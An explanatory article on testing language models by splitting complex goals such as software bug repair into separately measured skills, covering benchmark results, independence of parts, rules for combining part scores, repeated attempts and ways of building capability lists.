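# Atomic capabilities in language model evaluation: can a complex goal be tested through its parts?

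## What is an atomic capability, and why split a goal into parts?

An atomic capability is a skill that an evaluator of language models tests alone and does not split further for the purpose at hand. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, including computer code, and with access to tools they can work through long jobs as "agents". People mostly want them to achieve broad goals, such as a working program or a correct proof, which are awkward to test. Evaluators therefore often list the smaller skills that a goal seems to need, test each one, and use the results to draw conclusions about the goal, though these conclusions are sometimes badly wrong.

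Repairing a bug in a software project, for example, requires finding the faulty code, editing it and testing the repair. Evaluators mostly score only the end result, using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method for comparing models. The standard benchmark for this work is SWE-bench. One version, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks that human reviewers validated, as *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) explains. The model receives a project and a report of a problem in it. Its resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its changes pass a set of tests. Passing does not prove that the repair is correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

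Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, ran five combinations of model and agent software on all 500 tasks. Two had similar resolve rates, 77.4% for Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 and 78.4% for Codex with GPT-5.4. But Codex made a median of 41 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Claude Code, and 8.0% of its actions failed, compared with 3.3% for Claude Code. The failed runs also differed across the five combinations. Some agents worked in the wrong file, some reached the right file but missed the relevant function, and some reached the right function but made the wrong edit. The resolve rate scores all of these failures as zero, so a developer who wanted to improve the agent could not tell from it where to start.

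Separate scores help with this. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) splits the job a little differently, into setting up the software environment, writing the code change and writing tests for it. On 489 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same success rate on code changes (40.1% and 39.7%), but Sonnet did much better at writing tests (67.3% versus 42.1%). On the whole job, they solved 12.3% and 10.8%. Someone who needed tests for existing code could not have predicted the gap in test writing from the whole-job scores.

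Yet the gap nearly closed when the same models wrote tests as part of the whole job. In a review of the test code that ignores whether the code runs, the two models scored 91.0 and 74.4 out of 100 when writing tests was a separate task, and 68.6 and 66.0 when it was part of the whole job. A separate test measures a skill under that test's conditions, which may differ from those in which the model will use the skill.

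Another way to score the parts is to give the model some of them already completed. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents entire projects with no bug reports and told them to find and fix whatever was wrong. They then repeated the experiment on 20 projects containing 684 known bugs, giving the agents more and more help.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
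|---|---|---|
| The project only | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Files and line numbers | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Files and line numbers, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Reports, files and line numbers | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Reports, files and line numbers, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Lieret and colleagues conclude that finding bugs is hard and fixing them is comparatively easy. This seems right if "finding" means discovering a fault that nobody has reported. Sol scored only 19.2% when given line numbers alone, so knowing where to look helps much less than knowing what is wrong. Keeping many repairs going at once is apparently also a skill, though the list "find, edit, test" leaves it out. In the table, Luna had every report and location, and its score rose from 43.8% to 82.9% when it could work on each bug in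 a separate run.

### Capability, task and test

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, whereas performance is what it does on a given attempt. The distinction is hard to apply, and Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that researchers have no agreed definition of "capability". A model may fail because it lacks a skill or because it did not use a skill it has, perhaps after misunderstanding what the user wanted.

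Much of the difficulty comes from the words "suitable conditions". The prompt is the text that a person gives the model, and small changes to it can change the result. Many prompts ask for a chain of thought, meaning that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The prompt in *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025), a study of mathematical skills, begins with a request to think step by step. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model makes attempts and receives a reward for the good ones. All of these can bring out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that can add and, given a sufficiently thorough explanation of long multiplication in the prompt, can also multiply. Whether it had that capability beforehand depends partly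 on how "capability" is defined.

The number of attempts matters too. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a model that succeeds one time in five has a pass@5 of 67%. The formula holds for a single task and can mislead when someone feeds it an average. On the five projects with the most bugs, Lieret and colleagues found that Luna fixed 1.6% of the bugs in one run and 4.1% in ten independent runs taken together. With equal chances for every bug, ten runs would have fixed about 15%. Luna mostly fixed the same easy bugs again.

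A composite task is one whose solution needs two or more of the skills on the evaluator's list, and a decomposition is the list itself together with an account of how the parts fit together. People tend to forget the account. In bug repair the parts form a loop, since a failed test sends the repairer back to the edit or the search, and they can share a fault. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes an agent that overlooks a special case such as an empty input, repairs only the ordinary case, and then writes a test that covers only the ordinary case. (The remedy there is to train two agents by reinforcement learning, one to write tests and one to repair.)

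The parts of a decomposition can also be capabilities rather than steps. *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) uses a prompt to split each task into one to five "independent capability requirements, rather than execution steps". For bug repair, the two kinds of list look similar, but a list of steps leaves out the skill of reading unfamiliar code, which all three steps require.

An isolated test exercises one part while the evaluator removes or supplies the others. For the test-writing task in *SWE-Cycle*, the model receives code that someone has already repaired. There are many good ways to write a test, which complicates scoring, so Guan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read each submission, run it and mark it against written criteria. Claude agreed with human markers on more than 95% of the samples that people also marked.

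An "atomic" capability could be a skill that contains no smaller skills, or one that an evaluator has left undivided for some purpose. Almost no skill on a practical list is atomic in the first sense. Editing faulty code involves working out what the code should do, choosing a change and writing it in valid syntax, and each of these has parts of its own. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* lists "conceptual understanding" as an atomic capability, though it can surely be divided. An evaluator also cannot identify a skill's true parts from how the model was built. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that engineers test the components of ordinary software one by one, but rarely build modern language systems from such components.

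For most purposes the weaker sense is enough. A manager choosing a model to write tests needs one score for writing tests, and can treat that skill as atomic. A researcher trying to improve the model can't if they need to know whether its tests check the wrong things or leave cases out.

### What the split is for

The most common reason for splitting a goal is diagnosis. For example, *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system that repairs bugs in stages and requires the model to reason explicitly about what the code does in each stage. Running on the model MiniMax-M3, the system resolved 53% of a set of tasks with this reasoning switched off in every stage. The reasoning was then restored one stage at a time. The rate rose to 56% with reasoning in the search for the fault, 58% when it was added to the repair, 61% in an audit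 of the repair, and 68% in the final testing. Testing brought the largest gain. The order of restoration may have affected the sizes of the gains, but a developer would still learn more from these five numbers than from the last one alone.

Diagnosis requires people to agree on what counts as a failure of each part. *AgentForge* (2026) attributes 40.0% of 30 sampled failures to looking in the wrong place and 26.7% to a bad patch, while *SWE-Next* (2026) reports corresponding shares of 8.7% and 75.7%. Some of the difference may be real, because the two works studied different systems. But *SWE-Next* counts a run as a search failure when the agent changed a plausible place and fixed only part of the bug, which most people would not call looking in the wrong place.

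Stricter definitions also cause problems. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared the patches of three agents with the human repairs. The agents changed the right file in roughly 72–81% of failed runs on one version of SWE-bench and 59–67% on another. But only 21–34% of the successful patches changed all the functions that the human repair had changed. An evaluator who counted a fault as found only when a patch changed all those functions would mark most of the successes as failures to find it.

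When several parts go wrong, evaluators also have to decide which one to blame. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) assigns each failed run to the earliest stage that went wrong. This is a reasonable convention, but it undercounts failures at later stages. If an agent misreads the request and would have written faulty code even if it had understood it, only the misreading is counted.

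Evaluators also split goals to predict results on tasks they have not tested. *Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023) argues that a benchmark score justifies some confidence on the tasks the benchmark covers, but that people use language models for many others. If the same skills recur across tasks, a few measurements might be enough to predict results on many of them. In the context of learning, *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) counts H^T possible composite tasks for H basic skills and tasks of T steps. Ten skills and five steps give 100,000 tasks, which is usually too many to test, but testing the ten skills is feasible. To predict the task results, evaluators also need a combination rule, a formula that calculates a score for each task from the ten skill scores.

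Finally, some goals are too expensive or too dangerous to test as a whole. Running GPT-5.6 Sol once on the 100 projects in *SWE-sweep* cost about $7,000, with up to 12 hours allowed per project. Danger is a stricter limit than money, because evaluators can't let a model attack a working power grid to see whether it could bring the grid down. They can, however, check whether it finds flaws in a copy of the control software.

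### Earlier lists of skills

Testing people on separate skills is much older than language models. Schools have long tested reading and arithmetic separately, and psychologists have classified human abilities, often in hierarchies with broad abilities above narrow ones. In language technology, according to *Establishing Trustworthiness*, researchers divided language understanding into isolated tasks because those were what the available methods could solve. They then chained the solutions together and could inspect the output of each step. Models that go straight from question to answer have no such intermediate outputs to inspect.

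Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, objected that every question in existing reading tests needed several skills, so nobody could learn much from a failure. They introduced twenty toy tasks known as bAbI. In one, the system reads that John is in the playground and has picked up the football, and must say where the football is. Following a practice in software testing, they wanted each task to be a "leaf" test of one skill, as independent of the others as possible (what counts as independent is a separate question). Later tests could combine the leaves. They set the pass mark at 95%, which they admit is arbitrary. Their best system, a small network far simpler than today's models, passed sixteen tasks and failed those on counting, lists, spatial positions and finding a path.

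The bAbI tasks were not quite separate. An earlier version of the system scored 65% on simple negation, where the answers are "yes" or "no", and 47% on the plain yes/no task. Weston and colleagues traced the fault to a scoring function that could not represent yes/no answers properly, and a version with a better function scored 100% on both tasks. Other tasks were combinations of simpler ones. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) breaks twelve of the tasks down by the events in the story, the grammatical constructions and the type of question. On that analysis, task 13 combines task 11, on pronouns, with task 12, on sentences with two subjects. bAbI was still useful despite these overlaps, and *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) still used it ten years later.

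Weston and colleagues also cautioned that passing all twenty tasks does not necessarily mean a system is close to understanding language, although a system that fails one will probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning.

CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, arranges tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation or the order of events. The columns are three types of test: simple cases with known answers, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should push the output in a known direction. Testers fill in the cells, often using templates that generate hundreds of sentences. One commercial system for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed 76.4% of the simple negation cases. BERT, a research model that scored 92.7% on a standard benchmark for the same task, failed 74.0% of sentences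 like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list of capabilities as a starting point and say users should add their own.

Every list so far came from somebody's judgement about which skills matter. Anwar and colleagues ask whether researchers could discover the list instead, by decomposing a model's behaviour into "something like a 'basis' of capabilities". In linear algebra, a basis is a set of vectors whose weighted sums produce every vector in the space, and no vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If capabilities had such a basis, a model's scores on it would determine its scores on everything else, and no test in the set would be redundant. One method they suggest, taken from the psychology of human abilities, is to record many models' scores on many tasks and look for a small number of underlying factors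 that account for most of the variation. They warn that these factors may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a capability, and that developers who name them anyway could form false beliefs about their models.

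## What would it mean for the parts to be independent?

Weston and colleagues wanted each bAbI task to be as independent of the others as possible, and *Imagine Before Acting* prompts for "independent capability requirements". "Independent" can mean at least five things when applied to a pair of skills, and a pair can easily be independent in one sense but not in another.

| Claim | What it says | How to check it |
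|---|---|---|
| Separate items | No test question needs both skills | Read the questions |
| Uncorrelated scores | Across models, a high score on one skill does not go with a high or a low score on the other | Test many models |
| Independent successes | In one model's attempts at a task, getting one part right makes the other neither more nor less likely | Run one model many times |
| Separate modifiability | Something can change each skill and leave the other as it was | Change one skill and test both |
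| Sufficiency | If every part is right, the whole is right | Look for failed wholes whose parts are all right |

A test of bare sums such as 47 + 38 and a test of spelling single words have separate items, since neither requires the skill the other tests. But the scores would correlate across almost any large group of models, because bigger and better trained models tend to do better at both.

Uncorrelated scores don't guarantee that two skills can be modified separately. Suppose four models take a test of Finnish and a test of long division, and score 90 and 90, 90 and 50, 50 and 90, and 50 and 50. The correlation between the scores is zero, but fine-tuning one of these models on Finnish could still damage its long division.

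A model's successes on two parts are independent if, across its attempts, getting one right doesn't change its chance of getting the other right. For example, if a model reads two figures from a company's accounts and gets each right in 90% of attempts and both right in 81%, the successes are independent, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But finding the percentage change between the figures also requires a division, so reading both correctly isn't enough to complete the whole task.

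Success on one part can depend on success on another for reasons that have little to do with the skills. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put two mathematics problems in one prompt and allowed a total of 10,240 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for both answers. A long answer to one problem leaves less room for the other, which tends to make the successes negatively dependent. Misreading a request tends to make them positively dependent, because it can make every part fail at once.

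The idea of separate modifiability comes from psychology. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two parts of a mental process as modules if each can be changed without changing the other. Showing this requires two experimental changes, one that affects part A but not B and one that affects B but not A. For example, when a person watches a screen for faint flashes, brighter flashes should affect how well the person can tell a flash from nothing, while a bigger reward for spotting one should affect only how readily the person reports it.

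Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report evidence of this kind for language models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families 1,040 questions about planning problems, in which a sequence of actions must turn a starting state into a goal state. A statistical analysis of the answers pointed to two abilities. One is "operational reasoning", or working out which actions are allowed and what each does. The other is "structural enumeration", which includes working out what the actions can and cannot eventually achieve.

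They then gave Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of the reachable states. Its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Its estimated structural ability also rose, while the interval for the change in its operational ability included zero. Larger models showed roughly the opposite pattern, with much higher operational ability and about the same structural ability. These results come close to meeting Sternberg's criterion, but the interval doesn't rule out a small change in operational ability. Giving the model the list also removed the need to enumerate the states without making the model better at enumerating them.

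In the statistical model that Huang and colleagues preferred, every question draws on both of these abilities, and the questions about which actions are allowed were harder than average on both scales.

Sufficiency matters most to someone who wants to judge a goal by its parts, and it can hold even when successes on the parts are far from independent. Liu and colleagues describe a calculation in which a model derives a formula, substitutes the given values and computes the result. If all three steps are right, the answer is right, but a wrong formula will usually make the later steps wrong too. They also point out that sufficiency can fail, because an intermediate answer may be correct and still leave out an assumption that the next step needs.

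A model can also get the whole right with a part wrong, perhaps because it corrects the mistake later or remembers the answer from training. So whether the parts are enough is a separate question from whether they are all needed. The chance of getting every part right is a lower limit on the chance of getting the whole right if the parts are enough, and an upper limit if they are all needed.

### Rules for combining the scores

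Suppose a task has n parts, and the model succeeds on them with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The most familiar combination rule is the product:

P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Multiplying the parts' success rates gives the success rate of the whole if the whole succeeds exactly when every part does, the successes are independent, and each part succeeds as often within the whole as it does in its own test. The last condition did not hold in *SWE-Cycle*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's test code scored much lower within the whole job than as a separate task, so separate scores would have been the wrong numbers to multiply.

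The successes must also be mutually independent, which is a stronger condition than every pair being independent. Suppose we toss two coins. Part A succeeds if the first lands heads, part B if the second lands heads, and part C if the coins match. Each part succeeds half the time, and every pair is independent. Multiplying the three success rates gives a 12.5% chance that all three succeed, but the true figure is 25%, because C always succeeds when A and B do. If C instead requires the coins to differ, the three never succeed together.

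The minimum rule sets P(whole) equal to the lowest of the part scores. This is correct only if the model gets all the other parts right whenever it gets its weakest part right. That might be roughly true when success on every part depends on the same thing, such as whether the model understood the request.

A compensatory average, such as w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ with weights that add up to one, assumes that strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. That can be reasonable when a model can reach the answer in more than one way, such as answering a history question from memory or by searching documents. But the average is misleading when the task needs every part. With equal weights, an agent that always finds the bug but never repairs it scores 50%, even though it fixes no bugs.

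How much does the choice of rule matter? Suppose a model succeeds on each of five parts in 95 out of 100 tasks, and a task counts as done when all five parts are right. Each part fails on five tasks. If all these failures fall on different tasks, 25 tasks fail and the model completes 75%. If they all fall on the same five tasks, it completes 95%. Independence gives 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. In general, with no knowledge of the dependence,

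max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all parts right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ),

and no narrower limits are possible from the part scores alone.

| Parts | Success on each | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 32.8% | 80% |

When failures are rare and the parts are few, the product lies close to the bottom of the range, because independent failures seldom coincide. So for a model that is good at every part, assuming independence is nearly the most pessimistic choice. With five parts at 80%, the range is so wide that an evaluator learns very little from the part scores. Knowing something about the direction of the dependence narrows it. If getting some parts right never makes success on the next one less likely, the product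 becomes the lower limit, and the range for five parts at 95% shrinks to 77.4–95%.

Averaging over easy and hard tasks produces this kind of positive dependence. Suppose each task has two parts, and within each task, success on one part is independent of success on the other. Half of the tasks are easy, with a 99% chance of success on each part, and half are hard, with a 50% chance on each. The average score on each part is 74.5%. Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted completion rate of 55.5%, but the model completes 61.5% of the tasks.

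There is also a version of the product rule that needs no independence:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The second factor is how often the model gets B right when it has already got A right. An isolated test of B comes fairly close to measuring this if it supplies correct work on A, as *SWE-Cycle* does when it provides repaired code for the test-writing task. The results may still differ, because someone else's repair may be easier or harder to test than the model's own.

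### Which rule fits?

Researchers in educational testing have long compared rules of this kind, using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty from right and wrong answers. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for a test-taker's two abilities, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for the function that converts a score into a probability. Huang and colleagues fitted a compensatory form,

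P(correct) = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d),

where d is the difficulty of the question, and a noncompensatory form,

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

with a separate difficulty for each ability. With all difficulties at zero, a model with abilities of 3 and −3 has a 50% chance under the compensatory form and a 4.5% chance under the noncompensatory one.

The noncompensatory form with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both the compensatory form and a model with a single ability. It also did better on criteria that penalise extra parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one ability cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

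Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Their compensatory model uses only the sum of the two abilities, which is a single number, so in principle it can't fit any better than a model with one ability. A fairer comparison would use a compensatory model that lets questions differ in how much they draw on each ability, like the one in *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025), which has a weight for each skill in each problem. The planning results do support the claim that a product of two abilities predicts held-out answers somewhat better than one ability does, by 1.4 percentage points.

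Sternberg describes a more direct way to test a rule when only the whole can be scored. The experimenter makes two changes, each meant to affect a different part, and scores all four combinations. Suppose one hint raises part A from 60% to 90%, and another raises part B from 50% to 80%. If the product rule holds, the whole succeeds 30% of the time with no hints, 45% with the hint for A, 48% with the hint for B, and 72% with both. The hint for A multiplies the score by 1.5 whether or not the other hint is present.

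The *SWE-sweep* results include four such combinations, and they fail this test. Without bug reports, giving GPT-5.6 Sol the files and line numbers raised its score from 4.8% to 19.2%, a factor of four. With bug reports, the same information raised its score from 75.3% to 78.1%, a factor of only 1.04. So "knowing where to look" and "knowing what is wrong" are not two parts that line numbers and bug reports affect separately and whose success rates multiply. The most likely reason is that a good bug report also helps the agent work out where to look.

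### What happens with several attempts

Even if every assumption of the product rule holds, a gap between the parts and the whole can appear when the model has more than one attempt. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability a and another with probability b, independently, and that a prompt contains both. A single run solves both with probability ab. The chance that at least one of k independent runs solves both is 1 − (1 − ab)^k. If the evaluator tests the problems separately, with k attempts at each, the chance of solving both is [1 − (1 − a)^k] × [1 − (1 − b)^k]. Liu and colleagues prove that for k of at least 2, and a and b strictly between 0 and 1,

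1 − (1 − ab)^k < [1 − (1 − a)^k] × [1 − (1 − b)^k].

Suppose a = b = 0.5 and k = 2. Each of the two runs can get each problem right or wrong, which makes 16 equally likely outcomes. In nine of them (56.25%), each problem has a correct answer in at least one run. In seven of those nine (43.75% of all outcomes), at least one run solves both problems. In the other two, one run solves only the first problem and the other run solves only the second.

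The model in this example has no trouble combining the parts, but its score on the whole is 12.5 points lower than one would predict from its scores on the parts. An evaluator who compared pass@2 for the parts with pass@2 for the whole could easily mistake this difference for a compositionality gap, in which a model gets every part right alone and the whole wrong.

The effect is proportionally largest on hard problems. With k attempts at each part, there are k × k pairs of attempts, but only k of these pairs come from the same run. When success is rare, the chance of solving the whole is therefore about 1/k of the chance calculated from the separate tests. For a = b = 0.01 and ten attempts, the chance of solving the whole is 0.10%, while the separate tests give 0.91%. With a very large number of attempts, both figures approach 100%.

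The two sides are equal for a single attempt, so an evaluator can fix the mismatch by comparing the parts and the whole at k = 1 or by predicting the whole from 1 − (1 − ab)^k. Part of the result holds even without independence, because in a single pool of runs, solving both problems in the same run is never more likely than solving each of them somewhere in the pool.

A system that keeps its correct work between attempts can avoid much of this loss. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger assemblies into a watch, so he loses only the assembly he is working on when he is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption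 for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

Hora's assemblies are always sound, whereas a model may keep a wrong result and build on it. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure that checks each result, keeps the first one that passes, and allows up to R tries per step. Suppose that, as long as everything kept so far is correct, the check rejects a new result with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of accepted results are wrong. Then the chance of completing N steps with every retained result correct is at least

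[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

This is also a product, but it doesn't assume the steps are independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps being right. More tries reduce ρ^R but not α. In the paper's example, with 100 steps, 12 tries per step, a rejection probability of one half and an α of 0.0002, the guarantee is just over 95.6%. If α were 1% and the other values stayed the same, the guarantee would be only about 36%.

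### Two unrelated problems

Problems with no mathematical connection should be the easiest case for independence. Liu and colleagues arranged 500 mathematics problems into 250 pairs, each from two different subjects, so that the second problem never needed the answer to the first. In one comparison, four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters worked on the first problem and then attempted the second, under three kinds of prompt.

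| What the prompt contained from the first problem | Success on the second problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% |
| The answer | 57.2% |
| The reasoning and the answer | 58.3% |

The first answer should be useless for the second problem, but success was 21 points higher when the prompt contained it. The prompts also had different instructions, and the wording alone might explain the difference. Liu and colleagues say that the scores compare entire prompts and do not isolate the contribution of the first answer, so the result does not show that the models benefited from it.

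They also have no paired estimates of uncertainty, which would show how much of the difference between prompts on the same problems could be due to chance. With 250 pairs and four models, the 1.1-point gap between the last two prompts is a net difference of about 11 cases in 1,000, which could easily be noise. The 21-point gap seems too large to be noise.

The scores count a correct answer to the second problem on any retained attempt, regardless of the result on the first. They include attempts that continued from a fallback answer after the selection step found nothing acceptable, so they also aren't success rates for the pair. When one run had to solve both problems, eight models averaged 8.2% with one attempt and 33.3% with the largest number tried, which was 32 for one model and 128 for the rest.

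Even so, the comparison shows why the product rule is difficult to apply in practice. If a model solves the first problem half the time, multiplying by 36.2% predicts success on 18% of pairs, while multiplying by 57.2% predicts 29%. The evaluator cannot tell from the mathematics of the two problems which figure to use. Liu and colleagues accept that choosing problems from different subjects does not establish independence. Shared formatting and a problem's position in the prompt can affect both the success rates and the dependence between them.

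### Nearly independent parts

Few real lists of skills will satisfy all five claims, so an evaluator who required all five could rarely split a goal. Simon offers a weaker standard, near decomposability, in which the interactions between parts are weak compared with those within them, but not negligible.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the long run, the rooms affect one another only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room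 is enough to track the changes.

To make this exact, Simon puts the rates of heat flow between every two cubicles in a matrix, with cubicles from the same room next to each other. The large numbers lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small limit ε. How many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on how small ε has to be, which depends on how good an approximation one needs.

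An evaluator could make a similar matrix for skills, with each entry recording how much the score on one skill changes when another improves. The right ε would depend on what the scores are used for. If improving bug search shifts the repair score by two points, a manager choosing between agents whose repair scores are ten points apart can ignore the effect. Someone predicting success on a task with many parts probably can't ignore it, because small dependencies can add up.

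Simon also allows for exceptions, such as consumption in an otherwise nearly decomposable economy. Consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors, so he adjusts the definition to give it a special role. Following instructions may play a similar role among language models' skills, since almost every test requires it. If so, it would make sense to measure it separately and take it into account when interpreting every other score.

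This standard is borrowed from a mathematical result about systems that change over time according to fixed equations, and nobody has shown that test scores follow such equations. Simon claimed only "relevance" for his ideas in other fields and thought "application" was too strong a word.

Developers can control how strongly the parts interact. In *SWE-sweep*, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed nearly twice as many of the same bugs when each had its own run as when one run covered the whole project. Separate runs removed most of the interference between the repairs, so a test on single bugs would predict their results far better than those of a single run on a whole project.

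## Who decides where to cut, and do different cuts agree?

Simon's idea of near decomposability is useful only once someone has a list of parts. Evaluators usually get one by asking experts, asking a language model, or grouping the questions in an existing benchmark. These lists vary widely in granularity, which is how finely they divide a goal, and neither the questions nor the scores determine where to stop dividing.

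### Asking experts

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, started from human psychology. They collected abilities that recur in major textbooks, such as attention, memory and reasoning, and ten research assistants searched fifty years of literature for definitions and sub-skills. The team then merged some candidates, dropped others, such as fine motor control, and rewrote the definitions to describe observable model behavior. They ended up with 14 domains and 91 sub-skills in three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom and abilities such as planning and moral reasoning at the top.

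To check the list, two cognitive scientists independently read 50 research papers and marked which domains each paper studied. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70. Kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half of the cases, a kappa of 0.70 means that they agreed on 85%. So experts can apply the 14 domains fairly consistently. The two scientists did not label the 91 sub-skills, where agreement is probably harder to reach, and Fang and colleagues say that their procedure does not validate the supposed dependencies between layers.

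The domains also overlap. Language models used the list to label 15,934 papers and marked both "theory of mind" (working out what others believe or want) and "social reasoning and interaction" as main topics in 62 of them, about 31 times as many as expected if the two were unrelated. Some of this overlap probably comes from the definitions, since both domains include a sub-skill for taking another person's perspective.

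### Asking a language model

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, let a language model decide how to divide a domain into capabilities. Their method, Active Learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), needs only the name of the domain, which was mathematics in their experiments. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed broad areas and then specific capabilities within each area. It also wrote problems for every capability, solved them, and checked its own solutions in a separate pass. This produced 10 areas, 78 capabilities and 8,529 problems.

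The researchers inspected 180 of the tasks by hand. The model had accepted 159 of them, of which 158 had correct solutions, and had wrongly rejected another 14. The answer key is therefore good, but that doesn't show that these 78 capabilities are a sensible way to divide mathematics, which the inspection did not address. The researchers also found that many tasks within a capability were very similar, so a score may cover less than the capability's label suggests.

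*Automated Skill Decomposition Meets Expert Ontologies* (Le and Abel, 2025) compared lists of occupational skills generated by language models with lists made by experts. The expert skills came from an ontology, a formal hierarchy of concepts, that combined a French and a European classification of what people do at work. Seven models each received 288 broad skills and had to split every one into a set number of narrower skills. Le and Abel then paired the generated skills with the experts' by similarity of meaning and computed an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match.

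The scores were between 0.39 and 0.49. A stricter version gave a generated skill full credit if the experts had placed it directly under the broad skill, half credit if they had placed it deeper, and no credit otherwise. Scores on this version were only 0.04 to 0.14. The models apparently stayed near the topic but seldom divided the broad skill at the experts' level. But the strict score also depends on wording, because a generated skill earned credit only if its similarity to an expert's label reached 0.78. When the prompt included two or three examples of how the experts had split other skills, the strict score rose for five of the seven models, so some of the gap may reflect unfamiliarity with the experts' conventions.

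Those conventions are uneven. In the full ontology, 2,857 skills have at least one narrower skill, with a median of 2 and a maximum of 270. Le and Abel tested only skills with 5 to 12 narrower ones, about a tenth of the total, and chose that range partly for usability. A low score against such a standard doesn't show that a model has divided a skill badly. It would help to know how well a second, independent group of experts would score against the first.

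### Grouping the questions

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a benchmark's questions and their solutions. A language model writes a phrase describing the skill each question needs, and an encoder turns each phrase into a list of numbers, with similar lists for phrases with similar meanings. A clustering program divides the questions into groups and keeps dividing each group until it reaches single questions. Finally, a language model names each group by summarising the names of its subgroups.

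At each division the program tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the best silhouette score. For a question whose average distance is a from the others in its own group and b from those in the nearest other group, this score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart. If no division has a positive average score, the program stops dividing. EvalTree thus has a stopping rule, but the rule concerns the wording of skill descriptions, and no model's performance affects the shape of the tree.

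The model's performance matters when someone uses the tree to look for weaknesses. The program reports a group of questions if the model's accuracy is significantly below a user-chosen threshold, both on the group and on every immediate subgroup with at least 20 questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% at calculating combinations and arrangements but 49.1% at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

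Zeng and colleagues checked these reports in three ways. First, they measured accuracy on new questions that needed the supposedly weak skills, and found it was lower than on questions targeting the weaknesses that two rival methods had found. Second, they made up sets of results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree mostly recovered those weaknesses better than the rivals did. Third, they generated training data aimed at the reported weaknesses, which improved Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general.

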